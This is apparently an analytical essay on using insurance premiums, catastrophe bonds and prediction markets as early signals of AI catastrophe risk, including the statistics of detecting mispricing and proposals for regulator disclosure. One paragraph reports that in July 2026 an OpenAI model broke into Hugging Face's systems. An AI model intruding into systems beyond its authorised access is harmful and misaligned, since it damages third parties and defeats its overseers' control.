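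An insurer with a $500 million limit would lose the full $500 million in a $100 billion catastrophe, so it still has reason to care how likely one is. Outsiders could therefore use the price of the top slice of its cover to estimate the chance of a very large loss, though not how large the loss would be. The last $100 million pays only if a loss exceeds $400 million, and in the example its expected payment is $100,000 a year. If the catastrophe becomes twice as likely, that doubles to $200,000. The estimate would work only if the policy covered catastrophes and the insurer priced that slice by its risk. Nuclear insurers instead charged every power reactor the same minimum for their top layers.

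### How long a wrong price can last

Even an insurer that pays every loss learns from its mistakes only when enough losses arrive. Suppose careful operators of AI agents have a yearly loss rate of 0.5% and careless ones have a rate of 1%. The insurer wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a one-sided test at the usual 5% significance level. For each group, it needs about

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

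policy-years, where p₁ and p₂ are the two loss rates, and 1.645 and 0.842 are the values from the normal distribution for 5% and 80%. With rates of 0.5% and 1%, n is about 3,700. (Another standard approximation gives about 3,600.) By then the insurer would expect about 18 losses from the careful group and 37 from the careless one.

An insurer with 1,000 policies in each group would need nearly four years, during which most of its customers would probably have replaced their AI models. Frontier developers are too few for this method to work at all:

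| Yearly loss rates | Policy-years needed in each group | Time needed with five developers in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% and 1% | 830 | 170 years |
| 0.5% and 1% | 3,700 | 740 years |
| 0.05% and 0.1% | 37,000 | 7,400 years |

An insurer can charge the wrong price for years before its losses reveal the error. If it sells 100 policies at a price that assumes a 0.5% annual loss rate, it expects 1.5 losses in three years. If the true rate is 1%, there is a 20% chance of one loss or none in that time. The insurer would then conclude that its price was adequate, and might even cut it.

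Insurers can set different prices without waiting for claims. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* urges them to vary AI premiums with the quality of a system's technical controls, and notes that nuclear insurers have offered differentials of up to about 40%. The calculation doesn't rule this out, but it means that nobody could soon tell from claims whether a 40% surcharge was correct or the riskier system was ten times as dangerous.

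### What outsiders can see

The price of a large AI policy is normally confidential. Insurers outside the admitted market generally don't have to file their rates with regulators, and RAND found no standalone AI policy in the admitted market. Outsiders mostly have to rely on companies' disclosures, policy exclusions and news that an insurer has declined to quote.

A company's disclosures may reveal little about the price of AI risk, as Anthropic's prospectus shows. A cyber insurance executive at Liberty called the prospectus's warning about catastrophic losses "a signal" (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO warning on AI catastrophe risk is "a signal"*), but the warning doesn't include a price. Sellers reports that the filing also discloses rising costs for directors' and officers' cover. However, companies usually pay more for this cover when they go public, because they acquire shareholders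 who can sue, so an outsider can't tell how much of the increase is related to AI.

Exclusions are easier to see because insurers file many of them with state regulators. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and according to CSIS, state commissioners have approved over 80% of such requests. Most policy prices include nothing for AI risk, so an exclusion usually shows only that the insurer doesn't want to cover that risk for free, not how large it thinks the risk is. AIG, for example, obtained permission to exclude generative AI but said it had no plans to use the exclusion.

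On 10 July 2026, Verisk's ISO unit confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents. Six days later, Hugging Face disclosed that an intruder had broken into its systems, and on 21 July OpenAI acknowledged that the intruder was one of its own models. The draft exclusions would have been a correct warning about agents in general, but they gave no reason to suspect OpenAI more than any other developer or to expect an incident that month.

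A refusal to quote is harder to interpret. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon has said the insurance industry doesn't yet have enough capacity for the companies that build frontier models. An insurer may therefore turn away a developer it considers safe because it lacks the capital to cover it, while another may refuse because it can't judge the models.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that a developer is dangerous, and that insurers would refuse a dangerous developer 95% of the time but would also refuse a safe one 80% of the time because they lack capital or knowledge. By Bayes' theorem, a refusal should raise the outsider's estimate only to about 12%. If insurers refused safe developers just 20% of the time, a refusal would raise it to 35%. When insurers refuse most developers, an offer of cover is more informative than a refusal. With the 80% refusal rate for safe developers,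 an offer would lower the estimate from 10% to under 3%.

Even if insurers published their prices, it would be hard to infer AI risk from them, because loadings change for reasons unrelated to AI. In the earlier example of a $100 million policy, Insurer A charged $6 million, including $3.2 million for the cost of $40 million of capital. If investors began to demand a return of 12% a year instead of 8%, perhaps after a bad hurricane season, the premium would rise to $7.6 million. An outsider who attributed the whole increase to AI risk would think that the yearly chance of a loss had risen from 1% to 2.6%.

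In the cyber insurance market, premiums per policy have fallen while attacks have become faster. Total US cyber premiums rose by nearly 11% in 2025 while the number of policies rose by about 34%, according to Fitch Ratings figures in *Cyber-Insurance Growth Brings Rising Underwriting Risks* (2026), so the average premium per policy fell by about 17%. Some of the fall may reflect smaller firms buying smaller policies, but Fitch also reported softer pricing. Gallagher Re found that the time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its exploitation had shrunk from more than two years in 2018 to roughly ten hours in 2026. Better defences could explain cheaper cover despite faster attacks, but someone watching only premiums would have had no reason to suspect that attacks were speeding up.

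### Who would act on a higher premium

A higher premium might not worry a frontier developer much. Even the top estimate for Trout's compulsory cover, $200 million a year, is about 0.15% of the money Anthropic has on hand. Doubling that premium would be unwelcome but affordable. The developer would have a stronger reason to respond if the insurer threatened to cancel cover that the law or a customer required.

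Ordinary deployers have smaller budgets, so they should be more sensitive to price, but many may not buy AI cover at first. Neil Kessler, head of the wholesale broker CRC Specialty, thinks businesses recognise the exposure but expects difficult conversations about insurance budgets. It may take real losses to persuade them (Snape, *It may take real losses to sell AI insurance*, 2026). If businesses buy cover only after a major loss, premiums can't signal the danger beforehand.

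A regulator could make better use of an imperfect signal by choosing a response that does little harm if the signal is wrong. If a doubled premium led only to an inspection, a false alarm would waste some staff time. If it automatically halted the model, a safe product could be shut down because investors had demanded higher returns and pushed up the premium. An automatic halt could also undermine the signal, because insurers would have less reason to raise a dangerous model's premium if they expected regulators to stop the model before it caused any claims.

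### Terrorism, pandemics and ransomware

Past premiums show how often insurers charged for a danger before it caused large losses. Before September 2001, US insurers usually covered terrorism in standard commercial policies at no additional cost. Earlier attacks costing hundreds of millions of dollars had not changed this, according to Trout. The attacks of 11 September then cost insurers $32.5 billion. Many insurers responded by excluding terrorism or charging far more for it, and the premium per dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold. The chance of an attack can't have risen that much overnight, so at least one of the two prices was a very poor guide to the danger. Only the price before the attacks could have served as a warning, and it gave no sign of the danger.

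Life insurers came through COVID-19 fairly well. They had modelled pandemics for years, and some regulators required them to hold capital for one. Property and casualty insurers lost heavily on business-interruption cover, which replaces income when a business has to close. They had not foreseen long lockdowns, and many thought they had excluded pandemics until courts ruled against them. Two insurers could therefore charge very different prices for the same pandemic risk, depending on whether they had studied how a pandemic would affect their policies.

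Trout regards cyber insurance as a success. The WannaCry and NotPetya attacks of 2017 caused insured losses of about $60 million and $3 billion respectively, yet the loss ratio for US cyber insurance that year was only 32.4%, and premiums stayed stable until 2019. But Merck made its $1.4 billion NotPetya claim on its property policies. Much of the damage was therefore left out of the cyber loss ratio and fell on insurers that had charged little or nothing for cyberattacks. This makes NotPetya look more like terrorism before 2001 than a success for cyber pricing.

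Cyber loss ratios then climbed to about two-thirds in 2020 and 2021. Trout attributes this mainly to the pandemic, because attackers exploited public fear and the sudden move to remote work. Schwarcz and Wolff date the surge in ransomware claims to 2019 and 2020, so it began before the pandemic. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, was already a well-known risk after WannaCry. Insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums only after the claims arrived.

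Trout concludes from this record and the nuclear one that insurers price risks competently when they recognise them, even under great uncertainty, and fail badly when they don't. The distinction is useful, and the difference between life and business-interruption insurance supports it. But it is easy to apply with hindsight, and if every badly priced risk counts as unrecognised, no case could disprove the rule. Insurers knew about terrorism before 2001, for example, and had paid for attacks, but they failed to recognise how large an attack could be.

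Loss ratios are also weak evidence about rare catastrophes. In one estimate Trout collects, a one-in-250-year cyber event in the United States would cause $30 billion of insured losses, ten times as much as NotPetya. An insurer that charged nothing for such an event would still report a healthy loss ratio in a typical year, probably for decades. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that insurers correct their prices within a few years when losses are frequent, and that they sometimes charge for a rare disaster they have studied.

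By this standard, most AI cover today resembles terrorism cover before 2001. Insurers know that AI can cause losses, but most of their exposure is in policies that don't mention AI. According to CSIS, the reinsurance broker Lockton Re wrote in February 2026 that general liability insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks". Premiums for those policies can't signal danger from AI because they don't reflect its risk. A separate AI premium might, but *Large losses likely before AI becomes stand-alone insurance class* (Swift, 2026) reports an expectation that existing policies will absorb a few large losses first. The dedicated policies already on sale are the best place to look for an early signal, though their limits reach only about $25 million to $50 million.

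### Catastrophe bonds and prediction markets

Catastrophe bonds have two advantages over premiums as a signal. Investors can trade them every day, while insurers typically reprice a policy once a year, and specialist publications report the bonds' terms. The spread, the return above a safe interest rate, compensates investors for the chance of losing their money.

The spread also depends on how much capital is available. With the 2% expected loss that AI Frontiers assumes, the range of multiples on past bonds would give a coupon of 6% to 12%. If an AI bond's coupon rose from 6% to 12%, the danger might have doubled, or investors might just have become more cautious. An AI bond's link to technology shares would make its spread even harder to interpret.

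A modelling firm usually estimates a hurricane bond's expected loss before investors decide how much to charge above it. Much of the information in the spread therefore comes from the model, and nobody has a comparable model for AI catastrophes.

Pandemic bonds are a closer precedent. The World Bank sold $320 million of them in 2017, and investors lost part of their money in 2020 after COVID-19 met the trigger. A single payout within three years can't show whether the price was right. The chance of one was about 6% if the yearly chance was 2%, and about 66% if it was 30%. The prices of AI bonds would be as hard to check, since investors would hold a few bonds exposed to the same handful of developers.

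Prediction markets estimate the probability directly. A contract might pay $1 if an AI accident causes more than $10 billion of damage within a year, so a price of 3 cents would suggest a 3% chance. Such a market could include harms that no insurer will cover, and it needs no policy limit or insured victim.

However, traders have little reason to correct a low price in these markets, even when it overstates the risk. Suppose the contract costs 3 cents and a trader is sure that the true chance of an accident is only 0.1%. To bet against the accident, the trader puts up 97 cents and will almost certainly get $1 back a year later, a return of about 3%. If government bonds pay 4%, the trader does better to buy those. The price could therefore stay at 3 cents even if every trader believed the chance was 1% or lower. Paying interest on traders' deposits would mostly solve this problem, but many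 traders would still be reluctant to risk 97 cents to gain 3.

The evidence on accuracy at these probabilities is also discouraging. Economists have found since the 1940s that racetrack bettors tend to pay too much for long shots, which they could establish because they had thousands of races to study. To test whether events that a market prices at 0.5% actually happen 1% of the time, a researcher would need about 1,600 independent contracts, again for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Markets on AI could reach that number for small incidents, but not for catastrophes. Prediction markets also can't price extinction sensibly, because no one would be alive to collect the payout.

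Premiums, spreads and market prices would be more useful together. If all three rose for one developer while hurricane bonds and other developers' premiums stayed flat, a shortage of capital would be unlikely to explain the rise. The agreement would be weaker evidence of danger if insurers, investors and traders had all reacted to the same news story.

### What insurers would have to publish

US insurance regulators already collect a basic version of the necessary data for cyber cover. According to the NAIC's *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025), insurers have had to report the number of claims and their written and earned premiums, both for standalone policies and for cyber cover sold as part of a package. The same form for AI would show whether the market as a whole was charging enough, but not which developers were dangerous, because it would combine all of an insurer's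 customers.

To use premiums as a warning, regulators would need a few more facts about each large policy. The price of each slice of cover would let them separate the chance of a small loss from the chance of a huge one. The list of exclusions would show which dangers the price leaves out. Insurers should also report their expected loss separately from their loadings, and report the capital they hold for the policy. Insurer A and Insurer B in the earlier example both charged $6 million, but reporting these figures separately would have shown that one expected losses three times as often as the other.

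Comparing the prices quoted to different developers would often be more informative than looking at the level of any one price. If one insurer offered two developers the same limit and terms for $6 million and $7.6 million, the difference would be hard to attribute to the general cost of capital. A regulator could ask the insurer what it knew about the more expensive developer. Insurers would have to quote on a standard policy, because a developer with broader cover or a larger business could pay more without being more dangerous.

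Insurers would have good reasons to object to publishing their premiums immediately. If one insurer spent heavily on testing, competitors could copy its prices without doing the work, and several matching premiums would then reflect only one insurer's judgement. Removing names wouldn't protect anyone in a market with ten frontier developers. Insurers could instead report prices confidentially to a regulator as soon as they sold a policy, and the regulator could publish them six months later. The public would get the signal later, but a regulator with the power to inspect developers would get it promptly.

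Better prices also depend on information from developers and deployers. Schwarcz and Wolff want governments to require AI incident reports. They point out that Congress didn't pass a broad reporting law for cyberattacks until 2022, partly because officials had hoped insurers would gather the data. CSIS proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology run an aviation-style incident database, like the one suggested earlier for near misses. Trout also supports transparency rules, because they make it harder for insurers and their customers to limit liability by hiding incidents.

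Refusals should be recorded separately, along with the reasons for them. An insurer that declines to cover a frontier developer could tell the regulator whether it lacked capital, lacked information or had found a specific danger. In the earlier example, a refusal barely changed the outsider's estimate that a developer was dangerous, because insurers turned away most safe developers as well. If insurers cited a specific danger for half of the dangerous developers but only 2% of the safe ones, a refusal on that ground would raise the estimate from 10% to about 74%.
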